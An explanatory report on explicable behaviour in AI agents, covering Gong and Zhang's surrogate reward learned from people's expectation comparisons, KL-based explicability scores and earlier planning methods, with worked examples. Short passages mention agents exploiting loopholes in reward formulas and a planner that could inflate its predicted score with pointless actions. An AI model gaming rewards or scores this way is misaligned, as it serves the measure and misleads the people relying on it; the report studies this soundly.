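# Learning a surrogate reward from human feedback to produce behaviour people expect

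## When an agent's best behaviour is not what people expect

Explicable behaviour is behaviour by a robot or other artificial agent that matches what a person watching it expects. The term comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal. It has since spread to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Expectations matter wherever people and machines share a road, a warehouse or a rescue site, because people plan around what they think the machine will do next. These expectations depend on what a person believes about the machine and would like it to do, and the machine has direct access to neither. Some research therefore looks for a simpler substitute that an agent can learn from people's judgements of its behaviour and use instead of a full account of their minds.

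Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, illustrate the problem with a drone flying to a destination. In good weather, an observer would expect it to fly almost straight there, with perhaps a slight bend from moving air. In a heavy wind that the observer does not know about, that flight may no longer be possible, which leaves two routes. A smooth curve is the better one because it has fewer sharp turns, but a zigzag looks more like the flight the observer has in mind. Gong and Zhang suggest that the observer would probably find the zigzag more expected, though they did not test this on anyone. The zigzag is neither the drone's optimal behaviour nor the behaviour the observer had pictured, so an agent could not find it by choosing between those two.

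Gong and Zhang treat any such task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions. At each step, the drone is in a state, such as its position and speed, and takes an action, such as tilting left. The dynamics, or transition function, give the probability of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the drone got there. Wind is part of the dynamics because it changes where a given tilt takes the drone. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, perhaps a large positive number for arriving and a small negative one for each sharp turn.

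A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. When the drone follows its policy, it produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Any continuous stretch of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 adds about 35 to the return if it arrives ten steps from now and about 28 if it arrives in twelve. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and policy search does this by repeatedly adjusting the policy itself.

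Because both the policy and the dynamics involve chance, each trajectory τ has a probability:

p(τ) = ρ(s_0) × π(a_0 | s_0) T(s_1 | s_0, a_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) T(s_2 | s_1, a_1) × …

Here ρ is the probability of the starting state, and each step contributes two factors, the probability of the drone's action and the probability of the state that follows. A route can be improbable because the drone rarely chooses it or because the wind usually prevents it.

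### Two models of the same flight

The observer and the drone's designer are, in effect, working from different decision processes.

| | The agent's model | The human model |
|---|---|---|
| How actions change the world | True dynamics, T_A: heavy wind | Believed dynamics, T_H: calm air |
| What counts as good | Engineered reward, r_A, written by the designer | The person's own reward, r_H |
| Behaviour that follows | Optimal policy: the smooth curve | Expected policy, π_H: nearly straight |

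The expected policy is derived from the right-hand column in the same way as the optimal policy is derived from the left. The person expects to see roughly the behaviour that would earn the most reward, by their own standards, if the dynamics were as they believe. The two columns can differ in either of the first two rows. An observer who knew all about the wind but hated drones over houses would also expect a different route from the optimal one.

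Gong and Zhang assume a noisily rational observer, who mostly expects the better actions but gives the worse ones some probability, rather than one who solves this problem exactly. They concede that cognitive biases make this an imperfect description. Building the expectation from the person's own reward is a further simplification. It assumes that people expect what they would consider best, given their beliefs, but real expectations can be more cynical. For example, a passenger may fully expect a taxi driver to speed while disliking it.

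The agent starts out knowing only the engineered reward. It can estimate the true dynamics by flying and recording where each action takes it. It cannot observe either half of the human model, and its only evidence about them is the person's feedback. To keep the problem manageable, Gong and Zhang assume that the two models share their states, actions, starting conditions and discount factor. The observer knows the goal and sees the agent's actions and their results, but takes no part in the task. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) later uses the same pair of models and also limits the safety risk of explicable behaviour.

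### Wanting and expecting

The two models help separate three aims that are easy to confuse in everyday language. A drone does its task well if it earns a high return from r_A in the real wind. It does what the observer wants if it earns a high return from r_H, also in the real wind, since people generally care about what actually happens. It does what the observer expects if it flies the routes that π_H makes likely, and π_H depends on the dynamics the observer believes in.

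If the observer and the designer value exactly the same things, the smooth curve is best for both of them, and an observer who learned about the wind would presumably choose it. Choosing the zigzag sacrifices a little of what they both want in order to look right to an observer who is mistaken. This loss needs a justification, and Gong and Zhang's is that ignoring people's expectations can reduce their trust in the agent and make the team perform worse.

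The agent could instead tell the observer about the wind. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe two rival strategies. An agent can conform to the person's mental model of it, or it can follow its own best plan and explain, so that the mental model changes. Gong and Zhang think conforming is useful when explicit communication should be limited, as in a busy team, or when a surprise could be dangerous. Under either strategy, the agent can't simply adopt the person's mental model. Sreedharan and colleagues say the model can serve as a guide but not as an oracle, because it may contain plans that the agent can't carry out or can carry out only by using a lot of resources, such as flying straight in heavy wind.

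People also mix what they want with what they expect when they specify a task. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) counts a reward as misspecified when the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations. The causes it lists include the user's false beliefs about the agent and people's limited ability to work out what an agent will do with a given reward. On this account, people write a reward function with some agent in mind, and the actual agent may be different.

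Explicable behaviour also differs from legible behaviour. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the goal. For example, a robot hand moves legibly if it bends away from a red object to show that it is reaching for a green one, but an observer who already knew the goal would have expected it to reach directly.

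### Learning a reward from people's judgements

Designers have long had trouble specifying reward functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and city driving as tasks for which a suitable formula is hard to find, and describes agents that collected high rewards by exploiting loopholes in formulas that had seemed sound. The alternative is to have people judge behaviour and fit a reward function to their judgements.

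One early system, TAMER, took the judgements as ratings. In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), a trainer watched the agent and sent positive or negative signals. A learning algorithm fitted a function that predicted the signal for each state and action, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction. The agent did not add up predicted future signals, as a reinforcement learner does with rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer's signal already accounts for an action's long-term effects. In two test domains, lay users taught agents a good policy faster than autonomous learning algorithms found one.

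Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns a lower rating later on. Comparisons require less of the person, who only has to say which of two pieces of behaviour is better. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from such qualitative judgements in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, then made it work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots.

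To get from choices to numbers, one needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, also called a softmax rule. Add up the reward over each of the two segments and call the totals R_1 and R_2. The probability that the person picks the first segment is then

P(1 over 2) = exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_2 − R_1)).

If a zigzag segment has a total reward of 2 and a curved one has a total of 1, the rule gives the zigzag a probability of being preferred of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, and comparisons of equally long segments can't determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues liken the rule to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat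 the other.

The totals are unknown at first, so training adjusts the reward function until its predictions agree with the choices people made. The usual penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the rule gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if a person picks the zigzag and 1.31 if they pick the curve, and picking the curve pushes the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however clear the choice is. This keeps the predicted probability from rising above 0.95.

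Once there is a reward function, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the agent. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the steps ran in parallel. The agent acted to maximise the current learned reward, the system picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, people compared them, and training refitted the reward to all the answers so far. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and a typical answer took three to five. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious formula. Researchers later applied the same method to language models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace that move in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* and caution that reward functions were developed in control problems with a clear notion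 of success, which human preferences do not provide.

The Bradley-Terry rule also works for comparisons other than preferences. Gong and Zhang keep the rule but ask people which of two segments is more expected, instead of which they prefer. Each answer is an expectation comparison, and training fits a function, the surrogate reward u, to a set of these comparisons.

The new question matters because current reward learning methods assume that the agent and the person giving feedback share the same dynamics, whereas people's feedback reflects their misconceptions, as Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) point out in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. When the observer on the windy day is asked which flight is better, the answer reflects both what they want and their false beliefs about the air, and nobody knows how much each contributes. Those false beliefs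 contaminate the feedback if the goal is to learn what the observer wants, but they are part of what must be learned if the goal is to learn what the observer expects.

### Measuring the distance from an expectation

An observer who is only noisily rational expects a range of routes, some more likely than others, and the drone's own flights vary too. Comparing the observer's expectations with the drone's flights therefore means comparing probability distributions, and the mathematics of explicable behaviour uses two quantities from information theory to do this.

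Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. A drone that always takes the same route has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, a drone that takes the first of two routes nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33, and one that takes each route half the time has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two routes.

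The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution, q, accounts for outcomes that come from another, p. It equals Σ p log(p/q) and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the observer gives the zigzag a probability of 0.9 and the curve 0.1, a drone that always flies the curve has a divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.30, from this expectation. A drone that always flies the zigzag has a divergence of about 0.11. To reach zero, it would have to fly the curve one time in ten, as often as the observer expects.

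The divergence equals the observer's average surprise at what the drone does minus the entropy of the drone's behaviour. The surprise at a single route is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave that route. For the drone that always curves, the surprise is 2.30 and the entropy is 0. For the drone that matches the expectation, both are 0.33, so the divergence is 0. An agent can therefore lower its divergence by doing less surprising things or by varying its behaviour more, and it often has to balance the two.

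The order of the distributions also matters. Because the divergence averages over what the agent actually does, it becomes infinite if the agent flies a route that the observer thought impossible. It increases comparatively little if the agent never flies a route that the observer expected.

Gong and Zhang define the explicability score as minus the KL divergence between the agent's trajectories under the true dynamics and the trajectories the observer expects. Their agent seeks a policy that maximises the return from the engineered reward plus λ times this score. The reconciliation weight λ sets how much explicability counts, and at λ = 0 the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

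Computing the score directly requires the probability that the observer assigns to each trajectory, which depends on both T_H and π_H. Joint learning would try to infer the person's reward and believed dynamics from the same feedback. But someone may find a zigzag odd because they think the air is calm or because they dislike sharp turns, and the feedback does not distinguish the two. The believed dynamics also add many more values to learn. On a grid of 49 squares with four possible moves, they can require up to 9,604 probabilities, one for every combination of square, move and next square, while a reward function needs only 196 numbers. This raises the question of whether the agent must learn the human model or whether one scalar for each state and action is enough.

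## How planning systems learned to predict people's ratings of a plan

Researchers in automated planning faced this question several years before Gong and Zhang, in a simpler setting where every action has one certain outcome. A state is a list of the facts that are currently true, such as "the rover is at location 4". An action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the agent can take it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions from the starting state to the goal, and an optimal plan has the lowest total cost. The human model has the same form. Its preconditions and effects replace the believed dynamics, and its costs replace the person's reward. An expected plan is one that is optimal in this model.

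Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. Standing in front of the window might use the least battery power, but people would expect it to close the blinds or switch off the lights. The robot should therefore look for the plan that minimises

cost(plan) + α × distance(plan, expected plan),

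where α sets how much the distance counts, as λ does in Gong and Zhang's objective. The robot can work out the cost from its own model. Measuring the distance seems to require the expected plan, which comes from the hidden human model. Zhang and colleagues got around this by learning the distance directly from people's judgements.

### Labelling the actions in a plan

Zhang and colleagues assume that people make sense of behaviour by dividing it into tasks, such as interpreting a series of arm movements as "picking up the cup". Someone watching a plan can therefore label each action they understand with a task and leave the others blank. The plan's explicability score is the fraction of its actions that are labelled.

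In the worked example, a rover on a grid has to put a resource in a storage area and observe two marked locations. An observer can label each action "collect", "store" or "observe". The rover first drives to a nearby resource and loads it, and the observer labels both actions "collect". The storage area is now next to the rover, so the observer expects "store" to follow. Instead, the rover drives in another direction. The move is surprising, but one of the marked locations lies that way, so the observer can still label it "observe". Then the rover drives straight back. The observer can't see any reason for this and leaves the action blank. Three of the four actions have labels, so the score is 3/4.

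The third action counts towards the rover's score even though the observer had expected something else. A high score therefore means that a person could make sense of the plan as it unfolded, even if they didn't expect it. Zhang and colleagues measure predictability separately, as the share of actions at which the person correctly predicted the next task.

The robot has to predict the labels to score a plan that nobody has watched. Zhang and colleagues used a conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences. Its inputs are the description of each action and the facts that hold after it. The model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of labels by multiplying factors for how well each label fits these inputs and the neighbouring labels. Training adjusts the factors to make the sequences people gave more probable. Context matters because an action that is sensible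 at one point in a plan can be baffling at another. For example, the rover drove to the resource's location twice, and only the first trip received a label.

The robot can use these predictions to pick the best-scoring plan from a set of candidates or to guide its choices while building a plan. When building a plan, the planner generates a rough completion for each possible next step, predicts the labels for the whole sequence and weighs the resulting score against the estimated cost.

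A robot could raise a score of this kind by adding pointless actions that still get a label. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, because a label depends on the action's context and people would stop labelling such actions as useful. That is a reasonable claim about people, but the planner maximises the predicted score, so the safeguard works only if the conditional random field leaves pointless actions unlabelled as reliably as people would.

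### Testing the labels

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated rover, using a fixed rule in place of a person. The rover had secret places to visit, which led to unexplained detours, and the rule left an action unlabelled if it brought the rover no closer to its public goal. After training on 1,000 examples, the predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. That range is wide, but a planner mainly needs the predictions to rank plans correctly. When the rover could have two or more secret stops, the plans with the best predicted scores almost always had significantly higher true scores than plans chosen at random. Planning for predictability lengthened the average plan from about 23.1 steps to 24.6.

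The researchers then tested a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but people could not tell them from the light ones. In one case, the robot's optimal plan was to leave a heavy block in place and stack two light ones on it. The explicable plan moved the heavy block instead, which took more effort. The training set consisted of plans for 23 problems, which the researchers wrote by hand and expanded to about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks. Thirteen people then watched videos of the optimal and the explicable plan for each of eight new problems. They labelled the actions and rated each plan from 1 to 10 for how comprehensible it was. The only label was "building tower", so in practice they judged whether each action helped to build the tower.

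People labelled 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans, which they rated 9.65 on average, and 77.8% of the actions in the optimal plans, which they rated 6.92. The share of labelled actions was fairly consistent with the overall ratings, which gives some support for using it to summarise a whole plan. The gap between the two kinds of plan would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the test included only problems where a plan was likely to look odd. In the training set, the optimal plan was also the most explicable one in 19 of the 23 problems.

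### Measuring the distance from an expected plan

In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues dropped the task labels. Their raters mark each action 1 if they would expect it at that point and 0 otherwise, and the plan's score is the share of 1s. To predict the score, the robot computes the optimal plans in a human model, finds the one closest to its own plan and measures the distance between them in three ways. A regression, a function fitted to predict a number, then estimates the score from the three distances.

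The action distance between two plans is the fraction of their distinct actions that appear in only one of them. The causal-link distance is the same fraction for causal links, which are facts that one action makes true and the next action needs. The state-sequence distance is the average difference between the facts that hold after each step, with any extra steps in the longer plan counted as completely different.

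One of Kulkarni and colleagues' examples of an inexplicable plan is a car that changes lanes by edging left three times and only then turning on its indicator. People expect the indicator first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance, which ignores order, is 0. If each edging move depends on the previous one, and the human model also requires the indicator to be on before the first, the expected plan has three causal links. The car's plan has two of them, so the causal-link distance is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If a state records only the car's position and its indicator, the plans differ completely after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth, so the state-sequence distance is 0.75. A rater who objects to the first unsignalled move and to the late indicator gives the plan a score of 2/4. The three distances and this score form one training example for the regression.

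Kulkarni and colleagues tried four kinds of regression. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for a simulated car and 75% for a delivery robot. A linear method accounted for only 54% and 31%, so people were not simply adding up the three distances with fixed weights.

Searching for a plan with a high score is hard because each new action can raise or lower the score. If a car turns left, parks and then switches on its left indicator, the plan's score is 1 after two actions and 0.67 after the third. A partial plan with a mediocre score may also become the best complete plan. Kulkarni and colleagues' reconciliation search therefore continues after finding its first plan. It keeps extending the partial plan with the best predicted score until it has covered all plans without loops below a cost limit.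 Computer scientists call this an anytime search because a user can stop it at any point and take the best plan so far.

### The car and the delivery robot

For the car study, 20 licensed drivers watched simulations of 40 plans for 16 driving problems and marked each action. Four people rated each plan, which gave 159 scores in all. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 said, for instance, that the car should signal before changing lanes. A modeller wrote the majority answers into the human model and left out two questions that divided the drivers.

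Ten participants then rated plans for 13 new problems, and the explicable plan scored higher than the optimal one on every problem. On six of them, the two plans had the same cost, but an ordinary planner would not favour the explicable one because it treats plans of equal cost alike. On the other seven, the car's explicable plan had a higher cost.

The delivery robot had one arm and carried items on a tray. Its optimal plan for delivering a drink and an electronic device was to carry them together, which risked spilling the drink on the device. A domain expert supplied the human model, in which carrying both at once had a high penalty. The training data were only 40 scores, with two raters per plan. Nine participants then rated plans for eight new problems from pictures of the intermediate steps. They gave higher scores to the explicable plans, which used separate trips and were always suboptimal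 for the robot. Some of the optimal plans had the robot stack cups on top of devices, and these scored lowest.

The delivery result is harder to interpret than the car result because people who objected to the shared tray may have noticed a danger that the robot's cost function left out. If so, their marks reflected what they wanted as much as what they expected.

In both studies, someone had to supply the human model before the regression could learn. Kulkarni and colleagues defend this by pointing out that factories and households often have clear norms for how to do a task. But if the modeller gets an expectation wrong, the robot will measure how far its plans are from plans that nobody expects. Ratings can correct this only in part, because the regression predicts the same rating for any two plans with the same three distances, even if people rate them differently.

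The labelling method avoids this problem, which is why Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2019), in a short version of the distance paper, call it "model-free". Someone still has to choose the task labels, and the robot has to learn from the labelled plans everything it would have got from a human model. But the method doesn't have to determine whether a person left an action blank because of a false belief or a different preference. In this respect, it is the closer forerunner of the surrogate reward.

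### When people take part or change their expectations

In the studies above, people watched but had no part in the plan. *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, 2018) extended the labelling method to a simulated disaster site, where a person with an old floor plan tells a robot which room to visit next. Hidden obstacles sometimes force the robot to detour. The plan includes the person's commands as well as the robot's moves, and the robot replans whenever the person does something it had not predicted. During training, the system asked after each robot action whether it made sense.

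On four test problems, the explicable plans scored 0.820 overall, compared with 0.672 for a standard planner and 0.811 for plans that people produced by directing the robot. This is weak evidence, because the two planners tied on two of the four problems and every human command counted automatically as explicable, so a plan with more commands could score higher for that reason alone. Zakershahrak and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether explicable plans help a team perform better. Their robot also needed an approximate model of how the person would act.

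Expectations can also change with experience. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, assume that surprise fades as a robot repeats a task, though they too take the human model as an input. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, consider how expectations change during a single plan. For example, someone who thought a robot could only walk, and then sees it fly, will expect it to fly again when that would be useful.

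The method starts with a list of features that the person might be wrong about. Four such features give 2⁴, or 16, possible human models, and the robot assigns each one a probability. After every action, it raises the probability of the models under which that action was likely. An action's score is the probability that the person expects it next, given everything they have seen so far, and a plan's score is the average of its actions' scores. The robot can therefore choose early actions that make later ones expected.

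Hanni and Zhang tested this with 60 online participants, who followed a taxi's schedule one passenger at a time. Distant passengers paid double. The participants had reason to think traffic was light, but it was heavy, which made long trips unprofitable. Each participant saw one of three schedules.

| Schedule | Payoff | Computed score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Explicable, with fixed expectations | −2.4 | 0.161 |
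| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The active schedule collected the closest of the distant passengers and then three nearby ones, which kept most of the reward. Participants who saw it came to believe, correctly, that traffic was heavy, whereas the fixed-expectation schedule left people with the false belief that it was light. Participants who saw the active schedule reported less mental effort than those who saw the optimal one (p = 0.016), but the difference from the fixed-expectation schedule was less certain (p = 0.064). The scores in the table come from the robot's model of the observer, not from ratings, so the study gives better evidence that beliefs changed than that people found the active schedule more expected. The method also reintroduces the need for a human model, since the robot's list of candidate models must include the true one.

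### What fixed plans leave out

These methods all treat a plan as a fixed sequence of actions with known results, so they are poorly suited to a drone in gusty wind, where the same sequence of tilts can produce a different flight each time. Gong and Zhang's KL-based score allows for this variation.

Continuous motion is also difficult to handle. The state-sequence distance counts matching facts, so positions a centimetre apart count as just as different as positions a kilometre apart, unless a designer first divides the space into regions. Marking each action is also impractical when a drone adjusts its motors many times a second and no single adjustment means anything to an observer.

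Finally, the planners need a complete written description of what each action requires, does and costs. They use this description to generate the plans they score, and it also provides the inputs to the conditional random field. A drone that learns by flying has only a record of what happened when it acted, so its measure of explicability has to use that record.

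## How one learned reward can replace the human model

Gong and Zhang designed their explicability score for an agent that learns from such a record. In symbols, its policy π has to maximise

E[Σ_t γ^t r_A(s_t, a_t)] + λ × (−KL(p_A, p_H)).

E is the average over the trajectories the agent produces when it follows π in the real world. The distribution p_A gives the probability of each trajectory under the agent's policy and the true dynamics, and p_H gives the probability the observer assigns to it. The term in the last brackets is the explicability score.

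The agent can sample from p_A by acting, but p_H comes from the human model, which is hidden. Gong and Zhang argue that the agent needs only one number per step from that model and that people's comparisons can supply it. They assume the observer sees both the agent's actions and the resulting states. If people could see a drone's position but not its tilt, the score would compare only positions.

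### Why the score compares distributions

Gong and Zhang hold that a fully explicable agent produces each trajectory exactly as often as the observer expects, and that producing one too often counts against the agent as much as producing it too rarely. They therefore rejected a simpler score, the average of p_H(τ), which would reward the agent for trajectories that the observer finds likely.

Suppose an observer expects a drone to pass a tower on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40% of the time. Under the simpler measure, a drone that always passes on the left scores 0.6, while one that matches the observer's frequencies scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so a drone maximising this score would never pass on the right. The KL divergence, where lower is better, reverses the ranking. It is 0.51 for the drone that always passes on the left and 0 for the one that matches the observer's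 frequencies.

The same thing happens when people train language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call it distribution collapse. A model that only maximises a reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Penalising the model's KL divergence from a reference distribution prevents this. Korbak and colleagues accept that it can make sense to care only about the single best output in tasks such as translation, and one can raise a similar doubt about explicable behaviour. Someone who watches a single flight will on average be less surprised by the drone that always passes on the left (0.51) than by the one that matches their expectations (0.67). Matching matters more when the same person watches many flights and would notice that the drone never passes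 on the right.

### Four logarithms

The agent's probability for a trajectory is a product of factors from π and T_A, and the observer's is a product of factors from π_H and T_H. Logarithms turn these products into sums, and the starting factor cancels because the two models share it:

log p_A(τ) − log p_H(τ) = Σ_t [log T_A + log π − log T_H − log π_H].

In each step, T_A and T_H are the probabilities of the state that actually followed, and π and π_H are the probabilities of the action that the agent took. The KL divergence is the average of this difference over the agent's trajectories. Reversing the sign gives the score:

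score = E Σ_t [(log T_H + log π_H) − log T_A − log π].

The agent can compute the last two terms, since π is its own policy and it can estimate T_A from experience. It doesn't know the first two, but they appear only as a sum. If one observer gives an action a probability of 0.5 and its outcome a probability of 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.5, both contribute log 0.1, or −2.30, to the score. The agent therefore doesn't need to know which observer is watching, or whether people are surprised by its action or by the outcome.

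### Where reality departs from belief

Grouping the four logarithms differently makes the score easier to interpret. For a given state and action, the average of log T_A − log T_H over the states that really follow is the KL divergence between the true and the believed dynamics. For a given state, the average of log π − log π_H over the agent's actions is the divergence between its policy and the expected one. Therefore

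score = −E Σ_t [KL(T_A, T_H) + KL(π, π_H)].

Neither divergence can be negative, so each is a penalty. The agent can reduce the second directly by choosing each action as often as the observer expects. It can reduce the first only by avoiding states and actions where the wind differs from what the observer believes about it, because the agent can change neither the wind nor that belief. Gong and Zhang also conclude that the agent has an incentive to avoid places where its policy departs from the expected one or where the dynamics mismatch is large.

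A heavy wind that blows only over a lake gives the drone a reason to fly around the lake. If the wind is equally heavy everywhere and the observer doesn't know about it, every step carries about the same penalty, so the first divergence gives the drone no reason to prefer one route over another unless one has fewer steps. Any preference for the zigzag must then come from the second divergence.

In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) derived the same kind of penalty for a different purpose. Their agent practises in one world, such as a simulator, and must later perform in a target world with different dynamics. They add a term to the reward at every practice step, equal to the step's log probability in the target world minus its log probability in the practice world. On average, this term equals the negative KL divergence between the two dynamics.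 It discourages the agent from relying on, for example, a shortcut that a wall blocks in the target world.

In explicable policy search, the real world corresponds to the practice world and the observer's belief to the target world. Eysenbach and colleagues could collect a small amount of experience in the target world, and they estimated the penalty by training classifiers to tell which world a step came from. But Gong and Zhang's target world exists only in the observer's mind, so the agent has to learn about it by asking.

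### A one-step example

A small example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how these parts interact. A robot chooses once between a short path across a wet floor, worth a reward of 10, and a detour, worth 9. These rewards already account for the possibility of slipping. The observer expects the short path with probability 0.1 and the detour with probability 0.9. The robot's true probability of slipping on the short path is 0.01, but the observer believes it is 0.4. The observer's beliefs about the detour are correct.

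The divergence between the true and the believed dynamics is therefore 0 for the detour, and for the short path it is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.4) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.6) ≈ 0.459.

Writing KL_a for the divergence that belongs to action a, the robot has to maximise

Σ_a π(a) [r(a) − λ KL_a − λ log(π(a)/π_H(a))].

The best policy is

π(a) = π_H(a) exp(r(a)/λ − KL_a) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula. The first part does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at 0, when π equals the formula. Korbak and colleagues give the same solution for language models, with the original model in place of π_H and no term for dynamics. They interpret it as Bayesian inference, in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.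 Here the robot starts from what the observer expects and shifts towards actions with higher rewards.

The table gives the probability that the robot takes the short path. The last column shows what would happen if the observer knew the true risk of slipping.

| λ | Observer believes 0.4 | Observer believes 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Very large | 0.07 | 0.10 |

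At λ = 1, the extra point of reward multiplies the odds of the short path by exp(1), or about 2.7, but this is too little to overcome the observer's strong expectation of a detour. At λ = 0.25, it multiplies them by exp(4), or about 55, and the robot usually takes the short path. The two paths are equally likely when λ is about 0.38.

When λ is very large, the reward hardly matters, yet the robot takes the short path even less often than the observer expects. The observer thinks the robot might well fall on the short path, but it would usually stay on its feet, and this also counts as a mismatch. The score doesn't distinguish pleasant surprises from unpleasant ones, so an agent can lose explicability by being more capable than people think.

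### The surrogate reward and Proposition 1

The robot's policy in this example came from separate figures for what the observer expected it to do and what they thought would happen. Gong and Zhang replace these with a single function, the surrogate reward:

u(s_t, a_t) = log T_H(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + log π_H(a_t | s_t).

The idea goes back to a 2021 workshop version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, which describes learning the person's belief and reward directly as "possible but largely inefficient and unnecessary".

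To connect u with something that people can report, Gong and Zhang assume that the observer's probability for a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total surrogate reward:

p_H(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_t u(s_t, a_t)).

According to the paper's Proposition 1, exactly one function u makes this distribution match the one that the human model produces. If u equals log T_H + log π_H at every step, summing it over a trajectory and taking the exponential gives the product of the observer's probabilities, so at least one such function exists.

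The second half of the argument is that no other reward u gives the same distribution. Two distributions of this kind can match when the total rewards differ from the log probabilities, but only if the difference is the same constant C for every trajectory, because scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then removes it. Some trajectories may be only one step long, so u can differ from log T_H + log π_H only by C at any single step. But then a two-step trajectory would differ by 2C. Since the difference must be the same for all trajectories, C equals 2C, so C must be 0.

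On this basis, Gong and Zhang say that u holds the "necessary and sufficient" information about the human model. It is sufficient because it determines the observer's distribution over trajectories, which is all the objective requires from the human model. It is necessary in the sense that no other reward function produces that distribution. The argument relies on trajectories of different lengths, and Gong and Zhang write u as a function of the state and action alone, although log T_H also depends on the next state. They note that finding the unique u could require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which is infeasible, so they normalise the learned values instead.

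### The reshaped reward

The two remaining logarithms also have a simple interpretation. The average of −log T_A over the possible next states is the entropy of the true dynamics, which Gong and Zhang call the environment entropy. The average of −log π over the agent's actions is the policy entropy. Putting these into the score and adding the engineered reward gives a reward for each step:

r_A + λ (u + environment entropy + policy entropy).

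This turns the search for an explicable policy into a reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward. The original objective discounts the engineered reward but not the KL divergence. Gong and Zhang approximate it by discounting both, so that they can add them up step by step. As a result, later surprises count less than earlier ones.

In the wet floor example, the replacement works when u is exact. Averaged over actual outcomes, u is −2.82 for the short path, and the environment entropy there is 0.06. If the robot never slips on the detour, u is −0.11 and the environment entropy is 0 for that path. At λ = 1, before adding the policy entropy, the reshaped rewards are 7.24 for the short path and 8.89 for the detour. With the policy entropy included, the best policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponentials of these rewards. It takes the short path with probability 1 / (1 + exp(8.89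 − 7.24)), or 0.16, the same as before. This calculation uses u without needing separate values for the observer's probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4.

The policy entropy makes the robot vary its behaviour. Without it, the robot would always choose the detour, which has the higher reshaped reward. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning methods add the same term to encourage exploration and make policies more robust. Gong and Zhang stress that their term comes instead from comparing two distributions, but they expect it to improve robustness too.

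The environment entropy is more unusual because it rewards the agent for going where outcomes are more random. Gong and Zhang argue that the agent's choices matter less in such places, so its trajectories are more likely to match the observer's expectations even if the two policies differ. This is true only if u stays the same, but an observer who knows that a place is unpredictable gives each outcome there a low probability, which lowers u. When a step has two equally likely outcomes and the observer knows the odds, the entropy adds 0.69 and log T_H subtracts 0.69 on average, so the total is 0, the same as for a completely predictable step that the observer understands. If the observer is instead 99% sure of one outcome, the total averages −1.61.

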